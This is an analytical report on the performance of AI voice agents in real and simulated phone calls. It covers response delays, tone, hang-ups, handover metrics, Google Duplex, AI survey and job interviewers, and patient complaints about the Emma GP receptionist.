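Nine people preferred the standard system, and three had no preference. Some liked how the red light paced the conversation, and three said being interrupted felt more natural. Participants didn't rate the standard system as significantly slower, perhaps because the robot asked most of the questions and a pause before a new question seems normal. The systems differed in several ways, and participants knew about the differences beforehand, so the preference can't be attributed to interruptions alone.

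*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of delay more cleanly. In virtual reality, 54 participants talked to nine characters, such as a shop clerk and a hotel receptionist, who replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button when they had finished speaking, so the characters couldn't mistake a pause for the end of a turn.

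Delay strongly affected how quick the characters seemed but had less effect on what people thought of them. Leaving aside the variation due to other factors, delay explained 42% of the variation in ratings of speed, 13% in ratings of good impression, 6.5% in competence and 2% in discomfort. When participants named the character they liked least, 33 of the 54 chose one with the longest delay, compared with the 18 expected by chance.

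When the slower characters used fillers such as "Hmm, let's see..." with a thinking gesture, they seemed quicker, but their other ratings did not improve significantly. Delays could have a stronger effect on the phone, where the caller can't see an attentive face during the silence.

Neither experiment asked people to rate politeness. The closest evidence comes from *How Agents' Turn-taking Strategies Influence Impressions and Response Behaviors* (2011), in which people either listened to unintelligible computer-generated conversations or spoke to an artificial interviewer secretly controlled by a person. People found agents less agreeable and more assertive when they started speaking too early, and more agreeable when they left pauses. This needn't conflict with the results on delay, since people can take a short pause as a sign of attention but a six-second silence as a fault.

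Culture may also affect how people react to an interruption. *RESPOND* (2026) cites research showing that people sometimes talk over each other to cooperate rather than to dominate. An agent that waits for complete silence could seem cold to callers who expect some overlap.

### Words and tone that don't fit

The second source of apparent rudeness is a reply that would be acceptable in another call. A cascade's language model receives the same text, "I need to cancel my wife's appointment", whether the caller is cheerful or in tears. The speech synthesiser may then read the reply in the bright voice it uses for every call. A speech-to-speech model also receives the caller's tone, but it may still follow a company's instruction to sound upbeat.

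Some languages build politeness into their grammar. Korea Telecom's agent greeted each caller by name with honorific forms and used a humble word for itself. But the sample request it gave callers was a plain command without honorifics, which put the customer in the higher position. Ahn and colleagues found that callers varied in whether they used honorifics. The company had removed nonverbal cues from the transcripts, so the study can't show whether the agent's voice suited the caller's mood.

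Politeness depends on delivery as well as wording. In *Polite or Direct?* (2022), older adults tried either a polite or a direct version of a talking smart display. They judged its politeness partly by its pitch, tone and pace. People in both groups mentioned phrases they considered polite, so a direct agent need not seem rude.

More courtesy doesn't always help, either. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) describes earlier research in which people found a polite exercise robot friendly but sometimes insincere, while an impolite one made them exercise harder. The paper also warns that a chatbot's politeness can come across as excessive apology. A caller who has already heard several apologies may well prefer a plain answer.

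Repeated requests to rephrase are a common example of unsuitable wording. The agent makes them when it can't match the caller's words to anything it expects and falls back on a stock prompt. *Conversational artificial intelligence HeAlth supporT in Atrial Fibrillation Self-Management (CHAT-AF-S)* describes an automated service for heart patients that limits this repetition. It paraphrases its question, asks the patient to answer again, and moves on after two attempts. For some questions, the patient can press a key instead. Moving on avoids an endless loop, but a patient who has just answered twice may feel ignored.

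*Mm, Wat?* (2025) explains that current systems can ask people to repeat themselves but struggle to recognise when a person signals that they haven't understood the agent. If the agent asks, "Is this for a phlebotomy appointment?" and the caller says, "A what?", the agent may treat this as a failed answer and repeat the question word for word, whereas a human receptionist would say "a blood test".

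McKinsey's *When AI voice agents struggle* describes a company that received more complaints after launching a voice agent. The problems included misunderstood requests, generic and repetitive replies, and what customers saw as a lack of empathy. McKinsey advises on such projects, and its account doesn't separate the effect of the agent's tone from the effect of its failure to help.

### Insults and hang-ups

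Hostile speech has other causes. A language model learns from text that includes abuse, and although developers train it to avoid insults, a provocative caller or an unusual conversation could still lead it to insult someone. An agent could also insult someone by accident, for example if the recogniser transcribed a surname as an offensive word and the agent read it back.

There is little public evidence that this happens on live calls. In a widely reported case from September 2026, human contractors made some of the calls for Meta's AI assistant, including one that ended with a racist remark, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026), which cites Reuters. Landes reports in *Meta's Muse AI Used Human Contractors for Calls* that users did not know people were making the calls and that Meta withdrew the feature. There is no equally well-documented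 public case of a voice agent insulting a live caller. That is weak evidence that insults are rare, because companies hold the recordings and seldom publish them.

*Oh F**k! How Do People Feel about Robots that Leverage Profanity?* (2025) compared reactions to robots that swore, robots that spoke without swearing and robots that stayed silent. In its follow-up experiment, which had 98 participants judging by its statistics, the swearing robots caused the most discomfort, but participants still rated them warmer and more competent than the silent ones. The result probably understates how strongly a caller would react to abuse, because swearing in someone's presence is different from insulting them.

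An agent can also hang up on a caller without saying anything hostile. Phone agents often have a tool for ending the call, as those tested in *MTVA-Bench* (2026) do. A model can use this tool too soon, as in the freight call that ended after the haulier's recorded "Ok". Well-documented examples with live callers are scarce, partly because a caller can't tell a deliberate hang-up from a crash or a lost connection.

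### Angry callers

*VAmoS Part Deux* found no sign in its utility test, VAmoS Energy, that angry callers got worse service. Agents completed 30.4% of calls from angry simulated callers and 27.8% of calls from calm ones. They transferred 7.6% of angry callers and 4.1% of calm callers to a person.

The calm callers were concise and practical, while the angry ones were terse and impatient and became more forceful when the agent misunderstood them. They had no instructions to ask for a supervisor or make extra demands, and none of the tasks required a transfer.

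The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of anger, because the angry and calm callers had different tasks. Fifty tasks had an angry caller in all three runs, and the other 50 always had a calm one. If the angry callers' tasks were slightly easier, that alone could explain their higher completion rate. Differences between the tasks could also explain the difference in transfers.

Eight of the 14 agents did better with angry callers than with calm ones, five did worse and one did equally well. xAI's Grok completed 50% of its angry calls and 39% of its calm ones, while OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 completed 34% and 44%. Each of these percentages is based on at most 150 calls.

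Even a fair comparison of completion rates would miss much of what makes a call unpleasant, because the graders did not check whether the agent interrupted an angry customer or answered in a cheerful voice. To measure the effect of anger, testers would need to run every task with both a calm and an angry caller, and have listeners rate the agent's manner separately from whether it completed the task.

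## Figures from calls with real people: handovers, break-offs and hang-ups

A company whose voice agent is already in service gets calls from real people, with varied accents, background noise and moods. But unlike the designers of a simulation, it has no record of the correct outcome for each call, so it has to infer success from events it can count, such as handovers and hang-ups.

### What a company can count

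| Count | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Calls that end without a handover | Whether the caller got what they wanted or gave up |
| Handover rate | Calls that the agent passes to a person | Whether the caller needed a person, and whether they reached one |
| Hang-ups | Calls that the caller ends early | The reason |
| Repeat calls | Callers who ring again within a set period | People who gave up or went elsewhere |
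| Graded samples | Faults that a listener or a model notices | Rare faults, and errors that the transcript hides |

Suppose the agent at Fiona Marsh's surgery takes 1,000 calls in a month and hands 250 of them to the receptionist (the figures are invented). Its containment is 75%. But of the other 750 callers, 90 hung up before saying anything, 60 gave up partway through, and 50 wrongly believed the agent had booked them an appointment. Only 550 got what they wanted from the agent. If the surgery then made it harder to reach the receptionist, handovers might fall to 150. Containment would rise to 85%, even if the 100 callers who were no longer handed over all gave up in frustration.

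Repeat calls reveal some failures that containment hides. If the agent tells Fiona on Monday that she has an appointment on Friday but never books it, she will probably ring again when she finds out. That may not be until Friday, so a surgery that counted only repeat calls within two days would miss hers. The count also leaves out people who walk in or ring from another phone, and includes people who ring back about something new.

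Listening to calls gives the most detail, but few companies could listen to all of them. A fault that affects one call in 1,000 has an 18% chance of appearing in a random sample of 200. A language model can grade every call. In simulated tests, such graders agreed fairly well with people, but they had a written statement of what should happen. On a live call, they may have only the recogniser's transcript. If the recogniser turned "Marsh" into "Marks", the agent's search for Marks would look correct in the transcript.

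### Google Duplex and its human operators

Google has published handover figures for Duplex, its system for phoning businesses on a user's behalf. The original version, described in *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), could talk only about a few narrow subjects, such as booking a table or a haircut. It monitored its own calls and signalled a human operator to take over when it detected a task it couldn't finish, such as an unusually complex appointment. When Google added a new kind of task, experienced operators followed the calls and steered the system as it spoke, until it was good enough to work alone.

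Leviathan and Matias don't explain how the monitoring worked or how often it missed a problem. It would probably have missed some kinds of error altogether. If the recogniser transcribes a date as another plausible date, for instance, the conversation may contain no sign of the mistake.

A year later, Google told reporters that human callers began about 25% of Duplex calls and stepped in on about 15% of those the machine began, according to The New York Times' *Google's Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019). These figures imply that about 64% of calls (0.75 × 0.85) ran without human help. The newspaper also tried Duplex on more than a dozen restaurants and made four bookings, three of them through human callers. A waiter who took one of those three calls praised the voice as "perfectly human" before Google confirmed that the caller was a person.

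The only automated booking went well. The restaurant's manager asked for the date and the party size several times, and the system repeated them. When he asked whether there would be children, it replied that it was booking for a client and wasn't sure.

Neither of Google's percentages is a failure rate. Google had people place some of the calls as a precaution, for example when it couldn't tell whether a restaurant took bookings. Android Authority (2019) lists other triggers: a name that sounded like a prank, a phone number from outside the US, or a restaurant inside a hotel. The agent didn't place those calls, so it couldn't have failed on them. Conversely, the 64% would include any automated call that booked a table for the wrong night.

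Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* reports that 99% of calls were "entirely automated" by October 2020, and credits better language models among other advances. Looser checks before the call, or a shift towards simpler calls such as questions about opening hours, could also have raised the figure. The figure measures how rarely Google's staff took part, so it can rise even if Duplex books no more tables.

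Google's calling service has since become much broader. In November 2025 it began phoning shops about stock, prices and promotions (Google, *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*). *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Google introduced an experimental feature for its Pixel 11 phones that works through a company's phone menu and waits on hold. Two months later, Google Research's *How Google Duplex evolved to also call businesses for you in Gemini* announced that Duplex was now part of Tasks, the Gemini app's mode for carrying out errands.

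Duplex once needed a separately trained dialogue model for each kind of call, but the whole system now runs on Google's Gemini 4 models, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You*. Users can describe an errand in their own words, and the agent tells the business that it is an automated system. *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the calls are available in all but five US states and that Google warns the agent still makes mistakes. The percentages from 2019 and 2020 therefore come from a different system that handled easier tasks.

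Some handovers now go to the user. Before the call, the user approves a brief that limits what the agent may agree to, such as the latest table it can accept. GeekRadar's *Gemini can take a later table* (2026) explains that the agent can't pay or read out a card number over the phone, so the user has to deal with any deposit the restaurant wants. A count of calls that needed a Google operator would leave out these handovers.

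### Break-offs in a telephone survey

Surveys give cleaner figures than customer service calls because every respondent has the same task, to reach the last question. A respondent who quits before then is called a break-off.

Leybzon, Gillen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Telephone Surveying*, used a cascade to call 104 members of an American opinion panel. All of them had chosen to take surveys by phone, had completed at least one before, and were paid for each one. They were not warned that an AI would call, but it identified itself in its introduction and gave them the chance to stop. The team ran the trial twice with the same people, in March and April 2025, and improved the agent in between.

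In April, 70 people answered the phone. Of these, 29 hung up during the introduction and 41 answered at least one question. Of those 41, 30 finished, which is 73% of those who started and 43% of everyone who picked up. With so few people, the true completion rate among starters could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

The 29 early hang-ups can't all be treated as rejections of AI, because people also hang up on human interviewers, and no human made the same calls for comparison. The people called were paid volunteers with experience of phone surveys, so an agent calling strangers would probably have a higher rate of early hang-ups.

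The results from March were much worse. Only 42% of those who picked up got past the introduction, and only 32% of those who started went on to finish. The team found several faults in the calls:

- When a respondent answered "liberal" and the options were "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal", the agent chose "somewhat liberal" without asking.
- It misheard some uncommon words.
- It stuttered over some questions and left confusing silences before others.
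- Sometimes the agent and the respondent each waited for the other to speak.

For April, the team improved the speech recognition, removed the stutter and reduced the delays. The agent now asked for clarification when more than one option might fit and prompted the respondent when the line went quiet.

The rise from 32% to 73% overstates what these repairs achieved. In March everyone got a long questionnaire, while in April the software randomly chose between a long version with 123 questions and a short one with 46. In April, 57% of those who got the long version finished, so at least 16 of the 41 percentage points come from adding the short version. The questions, the days of the week and the number of attempts to reach people also changed. And the April calls went to people the agent had already tried in March, so those who disliked it may have known to hang up at once.

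Leybzon and colleagues cite research from 2000 in which 24% of respondents broke off an automated survey that had them answer recorded questions by pressing keys, compared with 2% when a human asked the questions. In their own April trial of an AI interviewer, 11 of the 41 people who started broke off (27%). The older research covered a different population and subject, and the long version of the new survey took about half an hour, so these figures are only weak evidence that the AI did no better than the keypad and far worse than a person. Only a trial that randomly assigned people from the same population to a keypad, an AI or a human interviewer could show how the three compare.

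Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* that AI interviewers already surpass keypad systems. Three of the four researchers work for VKL Research, the company that built the survey agent. They mostly cite abilities that keypad surveys usually lack: an AI interviewer can repeat part of a question, explain an answer choice, accept a correction, and read out the wording written for a human interviewer. These are advantages, but there is little evidence so far that they keep more people on the line.

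Break-off rates also don't measure whether the agent recorded the answers correctly. The respondent who said "liberal" in March would count as a success if they reached the end, even if the agent recorded the wrong answer. Leybzon and colleagues did not publish an error rate for the recorded answers or the transcripts. Tirumala and colleagues cite other research in which live transcription got about 10.9% of words wrong on average, compared with about 5% for the best systems. Such errors matter less when the agent can match the reply to a short list of options than when the respondent is explaining an opinion.

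When reviewers listened to the survey recordings, they found several replies that they struggled to make out but the agent had recognised. The agent also coped with crying children, traffic and television, although the team did not measure how often. In the utility test, by contrast, a television in the background ruined most calls. A reply to a survey question with four possible answers may be easier to recognise over noise than a billing request. The televisions in the survey calls may also have interfered less.

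Satisfaction scores have a similar gap. In April, 86% of people who finished rated the experience as neutral or better. The question came at the end, so people who had hung up could not answer it.

### Replies that come too soon or too late

In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) recorded the difficulties people had with a voice agent. They randomly assigned 1,039 people in Germany to a spoken interview about migration policy, a typed one, or a choice between the two. The spoken interviews took place in a web browser, so phone-line audio did not affect them.

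Among voice users, 55.6% had no difficulty giving their answers and 72.4% had no difficulty receiving the questions. Among those who typed, the figures were 79.4% and 83.1%. These figures include people who gave up early, so they are more informative than ratings from only those who finished. Voice users in particular complained that the agent replied too quickly or too slowly.

In a pilot, some people felt that the agent interrupted while they were still thinking, so the researchers changed its turn-taking settings. Most people in the main study then found the timing reasonable, but some still complained that the agent replied too soon or too late, as some people probably would with any single setting.

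People who had to use voice also dropped out more often, and those with a choice overwhelmingly picked typing. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speech, because the two versions used different OpenAI models and different screens, and voice users needed a working microphone. One clear advantage of the spoken interviews was that people said about twice as much, an average of 609 words compared with 300 in writing.

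The study also provides a rare figure on offensive behaviour. Fewer than 1% of participants reported that the interviewer said something they found offensive or inappropriate. The figure covers both typed and spoken interviews, and the researchers had already refined the agent's instructions by having colleagues try to provoke it. A rate just below 1% would still mean several incidents a day for a company that takes 1,000 calls a day.

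During the pilot, the team also tried GPT-5, which OpenAI had released shortly before the study, without changing the instructions. The model asked too many follow-up questions, so the interviews lost focus and ran far too long. The researchers went back to the older GPT-4o for the typed interviews. A company that switched models without such a test might not notice the problem until more callers hung up.

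### Job interviews: refusals and technical trouble

In the largest experiment with real people, Jabarian and Henkel (2025, *Voice AI in Firms*) worked with a recruitment firm to compare voice agents with human interviewers for real jobs. The firm received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field. Human recruiters assessed all the interviews and decided whom to hire.

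Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI, according to Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*. The same article reports that 3.2% of applicants ended the AI interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and that 8% of interviews ended because the system failed. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* puts technical disruption at roughly 7%. The two articles may use different versions of the results or define failure differently, but by either figure, technical failures were more than twice as common as refusals.

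A failure rate of one in every 12 to 14 interviews would be a serious problem on most phone lines. The average result can still be better because more than 90% of the interviews worked. The average doesn't show what happened to the applicants whose interviews broke down, or whether they got another chance.

The job applicants' low refusal rate may not carry over to other kinds of call. They wanted a job, which gave them a strong reason to put up with an unfamiliar interviewer, and they had asked for contact with the firm. In the telephone survey, 41% of those who picked up left the call before the first question. Customers with an urgent problem fall somewhere between these two groups, because they have a reason to stay on the line but also a reason to demand a person.

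Counts from the calls also leave out work that the agent creates elsewhere. eWeek reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as those led by people. A surgery might also have extra work if its receptionist had to check every booking the agent made, even on calls that counted as contained.

### Hang-ups on business lines

The largest public analysis of ordinary incoming calls among those cited here is by Upfirst, a company that sells AI receptionists. It covered 450,702 calls to 503 AI receptionists that had each taken at least 200 calls. *AI Customer Service Shift* (2026), by the news agency ANI, summarises the results.

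Settings such as the greeting, voice and training explained only about 13% of the difference in hang-up rates between businesses. Many callers hung up within seconds, before saying anything to the agent. Some of these calls were presumably wrong numbers or automated sales calls, and others may have come from people who hang up on any voice that sounds recorded. Upfirst's co-founder, Alfredo Salkeld, advises companies to judge an agent only on calls in which the caller speaks.

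That advice is sensible for measuring how well the agent handles a conversation. But following it also excludes anybody who hung up because they heard an AI, and a business would want to know about those calls. It would be better to report the two groups separately.

The analysis compares businesses that all use Upfirst's product, so it cannot detect a fault that affects them all equally. If a fault made one caller in ten hang up at every business, it would add nothing to the differences between them. The 13% therefore doesn't mean that the agent is responsible for only 13% of hang-ups. Upfirst also has a commercial interest in the conclusion that most hang-ups are not the agent's fault, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

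Agents that disclosed they were AI had about 20% fewer hang-ups. Hang-up rates were also lower when the greeting named the business or ended with a question, and when the agent could book appointments or transfer calls. They did not differ measurably with the sex of the voice or the length of the greeting. These are only associations because the settings were not assigned at random. For example, a business that takes care over its greeting may also have a better-known phone number or more patient customers. A company could test the effect of disclosure by turning it on for a random half of its calls, where the law allows calls without it.

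### Failures inside typed business agents

None of these counts shows which step of a call went wrong. Two studies of business agents identified the step that failed, but both examined agents that worked in text, so neither measured how often a voice agent mishears or interrupts.

The 35 agents in *PRISM* are chat agents that Yellow.ai runs for other companies, for jobs such as cancelling subscriptions and handling billing disputes. Before any improvements to the agents' draft instructions, 34% of failures were skipped tool calls, 28% were jumps to the end of a procedure, 22% were broken rules and 16% were steps in the wrong order. These percentages come from simulated chats, although *PRISM* at one point describes them as failures in production.

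The paper's headline figure, "99% production reliability", comes from scripted tests rather than calls with customers. Once an agent's instructions had passed its tests, the software repeated the whole set every day for three weeks, and 728 of the 735 daily runs had no failures. The customer's lines came from a fixed script and the tools returned prepared answers. The tests therefore could not detect failures caused by a broken booking system or an unexpected question, so an agent that scored 99% could still fail far more than 1% of its customers in live calls.

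Chance alone would be enough to explain the seven failed runs, which PRISM attributes to gradual changes in the language model's behaviour. Each agent had 52 tests on average, and about 38,000 individual tests ran over the three weeks. If each test had a 1 in 5,500 chance of failing at random, about seven would fail even if the model had not changed.

*AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) covers typed workflows in customer service, data analysis and document processing. In 523 records of agents at work, the most common failures were wrong details in a tool call (22%) and choosing the wrong tool (18%). Agents also misunderstood the goal (12%), lost track of earlier information (11%) and missed steps (8%). The figure for missed steps is far below PRISM's share for skipped tool calls. The two studies categorize failures differently, and PRISM's agents had unfinished instructions, so neither breakdown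 is a reliable guide to another company's agent.

In a separate set of 450 tests based on past customer requests, 63% of failing steps carried over an error from an earlier step. Similarly, a misheard surname on a phone call would make every later step that relied on it look wrong.

Guo and colleagues then measured how many failures different checks would find. Human experts had marked 195 of 987 steps as failures. A language model that checked only the agent's final output caught 41% of these failures, while one that checked every step and traced the links between steps caught 89%. Some of the failures the first check missed may have been harmless, because an agent can make a bad tool call, notice the error and try again. Others, such as a skipped identity check, would be serious.

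The better check also wrongly flagged 7% of sound steps. That was tolerable in the test, where a fifth of the steps were failures, because the check would have produced about 174 correct warnings and 55 false ones. If only one step in 100 failed in live service, the same check would raise about eight false alarms for every real failure it caught, and somebody would have to listen to all nine calls to find the real one.

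## Complaints, incidents and customer surveys

A voice agent can fail someone without the failure showing up in the company's figures. Accounts that people gave to watchdogs, journalists and pollsters have revealed failures that nobody had tested for. One well-documented case is Emma, an AI receptionist that answers the phone for GP surgeries (family doctors' practices) in England.

### How Emma takes a call

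QuantumLoopAI, which makes Emma, says it reaches over two million patients and hundreds of surgeries. Healthwatch Doncaster's *Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) explains how Emma and similar systems work. The agent answers at once, however many people are ringing, and asks each caller why they are calling. It usually takes their name, date of birth and address, then sends the surgery a written request. A member of staff reads the request and decides what to do.

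A person makes that decision, so Emma is less likely to book the wrong appointment than the agent in Fiona Marsh's invented call. But a patient Emma can't understand may never reach that person.

### Accents, spelling and a postcode

In August 2026 Healthwatch Rotherham, part of a network that collects patients' views of health services in England, reported that the AI receptionist Emma handled regional accents and speech impediments badly. Tech Times UK's *NHS AI Receptionist Can't Understand Yorkshire Accents* (2026) quotes the branch's manager, Kym Gleeson, who said that accents vary a good deal even within South Yorkshire. Some patients had started going to the surgery in person. Landymore's *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (2026) quotes another patient who could never make Emma understand, hung up and did not try to book again.

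Healthwatch Doncaster spent six months asking patients and surgeries across South Yorkshire about Emma and similar systems, and trouble with the local accent came up more than anything else. One patient rang four times without getting her answers across. At one surgery, the system couldn't take down a patient's postcode.

A postcode is as hard to recognise as a booking code, though software could check the answer against a list of local postcodes. The accent may not be the whole explanation, since most of the recognisers that Haq and colleagues tested on bank queries performed only slightly differently across British accents.

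When the system can't make out a word, it asks the caller to spell it, sometimes in the phonetic alphabet ("M for Mike"). The request is reasonable, because a misheard medicine could lead to the wrong prescription. Ray and Barres found that a fixed checking procedure made agents more accurate, but their simulated callers could always spell, whereas many patients can't spell the names of their medicines. Healthwatch Doncaster points out that people with strong accents or names that are uncommon in English are the most likely to be asked.

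One woman rang her surgery because she needed to see a doctor that day and an app had offered her an appointment a week away. She was in serious pain and ended up in tears as the automated system repeated itself and failed to understand her. After she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to A&E, the hospital emergency department, and she hung up. That advice can be right for someone in serious pain, so it doesn't prove the system made a mistake. But the surgery's figures would record only that the system had answered her call.

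South West Clinical Senate (2026), an NHS advisory body, reports similar complaints. It quotes a patient with learning difficulties and speech issues who couldn't get an AI system to understand a prescription order. Another patient booked an appointment after several tries, but the surgery had no record of it when they arrived. Either patient might have been using a website or an app instead of the phone.

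### A patient recovering from a stroke

Corbeels (2026), in *AI Receptionist Risks for Small Businesses*, relays the account of a 71-year-old woman who tried five times to book an appointment after a stroke but could not get past Emma, the surgery's AI receptionist. The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea* adds that the stroke had left her speech fragmented and affected her right side. She could hold the handset with only one hand, so she needed the speakerphone, but Emma asked her not to use it. She registered with another practice, and her old surgery has since withdrawn the system.

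Her case shows why testers can't treat uncommon conditions as independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of callers have impaired speech and 5% of callers need a speakerphone. If the two were unrelated, one caller in 2,000 would have both. If half the callers with impaired speech needed a speakerphone, because one illness often causes both problems, one in 200 would.

As Corbeels notes, the reporting does not establish whether the same problem affected other patients, or how often. It also does not show how much of the trouble came from her speech and how much from the speakerphone.

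Human receptionists fail some patients too. One patient who stammers told STAMMA, a British charity, that staff should know that rushing people or laughing at them makes their anxiety worse. The patient would have preferred to book online or by email. Since 2016 the NHS Accessible Information Standard has required practices to record and meet patients' communication needs, whether a person or a machine answers the phone.

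### When patients go to the surgery instead

An agent's failures can also affect people who had no trouble with it. Healthwatch Doncaster describes a surgery that brought Emma in because it kept losing receptionists and couldn't recruit replacements. Patients who couldn't use Emma began queueing outside before the doors opened at eight. They took all the same-day appointments before callers had finished answering Emma's questions on the phone.

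The callers accused the people at the door of jumping the queue, and aggression towards the receptionists rose sharply. The surgery then stopped same-day bookings in person, which removed the only route that had worked for patients who couldn't manage the phone. It has since turned Emma off, but it still has trouble keeping staff.

A simulated call could not have revealed this problem, because each test has one caller and a diary that nobody else is using. Even a caller whom Emma understood perfectly could miss out on an appointment because Emma had failed another caller.

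### What surgeries gained

Surgeries had good reasons to want help answering calls. In a small survey by Age UK, a charity for older people, 26% of respondents usually waited half an hour or more to speak to someone at their surgery, and 7% had never got through. At another practice that Healthwatch Doncaster followed, patients' most common complaint had been that they couldn't get through on the phone. That practice worked hard at running its system and still uses it successfully.

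NDTV's *Meet EMMA* reports that Joan Downing, a 70-year-old in Doncaster who cares for her brother, used to give up in the phone queue. After her surgery introduced Emma, she once had a call back within 15 minutes. Gleeson also accepts that Emma has sped up calls overall. Many younger patients told Healthwatch Doncaster that they preferred leaving a request to waiting for a receptionist.

The surgeries did not necessarily save money. One practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that the system cost as much as a full-time employee, and another surgery told its patients that it cost more than a receptionist. Neither surgery had cut any reception jobs.

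A surgery in Barnsley has used its system longer than any other that Healthwatch Doncaster found. Staff morale collapsed at first and the local accent caused problems, so the manager wanted to stop. After six months, she said she would do it again.

Healthwatch Doncaster concludes that surgeries can fix most of the problems themselves. They can choose which words put a caller straight through to staff, and how many times a caller must ask before being put through. They can also keep a list of patients' phone numbers so that calls from those numbers always go to a person, but hardly any patients know the list exists. Some surgeries let patients join it only by email or an online form.

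Careful preparation doesn't guarantee success, though. In *Dear AI EMMA -You're fired!*, Cellan-Jones describes his own surgery, Gordon House in west London. Before adopting the AI agent Emma, the surgery consulted other practices, set up a trial phone number and trained its staff. Emma ended the morning rush at first, but it recorded a patient's name as "Pizza" instead of Peter. When someone asked for medication, it didn't ask which one, so staff had to ring back.

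More and more patients refused to talk to Emma and learned how to force a transfer to a receptionist, and the phone queues returned. The surgery gave notice that it would stop using the system. So settings and staffing probably matter, but the difference between surgeries may also depend on their patients. Nobody has tested the same settings at several surgeries.

### QuantumLoopAI's reply

QuantumLoopAI says that it trained Emma on a wide range of accents and dialects and that Emma supports 17 languages besides English. Emma transfers the call to reception if it can't understand or deal with a request, and callers can ask for a member of staff at any time. According to the company, feedback has been overwhelmingly positive, and more than 90% of patients report an improvement.

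Part of this is consistent with the complaints. A caller may be able to ask for a person at any time but have to ask more than once, if the surgery has set the system up that way. An automatic transfer also depends on Emma detecting that it has misunderstood, and it presumably did not detect that "Pizza" was wrong.

The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many patients the company asked, and when. Like the satisfaction scores in the telephone survey, it may leave out everyone who hung up. Patients may also have been comparing Emma with a half-hour queue, so they could have reported an improvement even if Emma didn't understand them well. Even if the figure held for all two million patients, up to 200,000 would have seen no improvement, and some could be worse off.

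### Why complaints don't give a failure rate

Complaints have the opposite bias because, as Healthwatch Doncaster acknowledges, people tend to get in touch when something has gone wrong. As an invented example, suppose Emma fails 30 of a surgery's 1,000 callers. If 10 of those 30 contact Healthwatch, and so do 10 of the other 970, half the accounts it receives will be complaints even though 97% of callers had no trouble.

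Complaints can also make a problem look smaller than it is. If 29 of the 30 give up or move to another surgery without telling anyone, their original surgery will hear of only one failure. Patients who had changed surgery told Healthwatch Doncaster that they no longer believed they could reach their doctor, but they would not appear in their old surgery's complaint figures.

The samples are also small. According to Healthwatch Rotherham's *August 2026* (2026), the branch engaged with 50 people that month, on subjects that also included dentists and hospitals. A few dozen conversations can show that a kind of failure happens and how it affects people. Healthwatch Doncaster included only problems that more than one person had raised, at more than one surgery, so these problems are unlikely to be one-off accidents. But complaints cannot give a failure rate without a count of all the calls.

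### What would settle the disagreement

Four figures would go a long way:

- the share of callers who spoke to Emma but hung up before it had sent a request or transferred them
- the share who rang again or came to the surgery the same day
- the number of times callers had to ask for a person, and the share who reached one
- the share of written requests that matched what the caller had said, judged by someone listening to the recording

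Surgeries would need to compare the first three with the same measures from before Emma, as far as their old phone records allow. They would also need separate figures for patients with communication needs, and they should already have those needs on record. At 350 to 400 calls a day, the number Gordon House's receptionists were taking, a surgery gets 7,000 to 8,000 calls in a month of 20 working days. If 1% of those came from patients with communication needs, that would be 70 to 80 calls, enough to distinguish a hang-up rate of 40% from one of 10%, but not 12% from 10%. The count would leave out patients whose calls bypass Emma.

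Much of this information already exists. QuantumLoop Technologies' *EMMA AI*, an entry in a government software catalogue, lists abandoned calls, redirections, callers' ages and repeat callers among the data the company's dashboard records. By default, the company keeps transcripts for up to eight years but recordings for only 30 days. Anyone investigating a two-month-old complaint might therefore have only the transcript, in which a mishearing can be hard to spot.

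The total number of calls may be harder to find. NHS England publishes monthly counts of incoming calls at each practice, including *Cloud Based Telephony Data in General Practice, March 2026* (2026). But NHS North East London's *Virtual (AI) Receptionist Solutions* (2026) warns that practices and their phone suppliers may no longer see the total number of calls once an AI receptionist takes them.

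Suppliers would also have to define their terms. X-on Health, which sells another voice agent to surgeries, reports 7,225 completed consultations and a 71% success rate. If 7,225 is the number of successes, patients made about 10,200 attempts, of which nearly 3,000 failed. If it is the total, about 2,100 failed, and the figures leave out anyone who gave up before the end.

### Drive-through ordering

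Fast-food chains have had similar trouble with voice agents that take orders at drive-throughs. In July 2024, McDonald's ended a test with IBM that had covered more than 100 American restaurants. Customers had posted videos of orders that included food they hadn't asked for. McDonald's said at the time that it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future.

Taco Bell put voice agents in more than 500 drive-throughs. In August 2025 it told The Wall Street Journal that it was reconsidering where to use them, after customers complained of errors and played pranks. In one widely shared video, a customer ordered 18,000 cups of water. The company said the agents had successfully handled two million orders, and that staff might do better than the agents at busy restaurants.

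The videos have the same bias as complaints about Emma, but to a greater degree, because people share the funniest failures. A simple limit on quantities would stop an order for 18,000 cups but wouldn't catch one extra portion of chicken. Drive-through customers have an advantage over patients on the phone because they can often see the order on a screen and will meet an employee at the window.

### A poll of American customers

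Unlike complaints, a survey of the general public also includes people who had no reason to complain. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, June 2026) reported a poll of 1,001 American adults. Asked for their biggest frustration with customer service, 25.9% chose "talking to a bot that doesn't understand me". Long hold times came second with 22.8%, a gap small enough to be chance, and repeated transfers got 13.4%.

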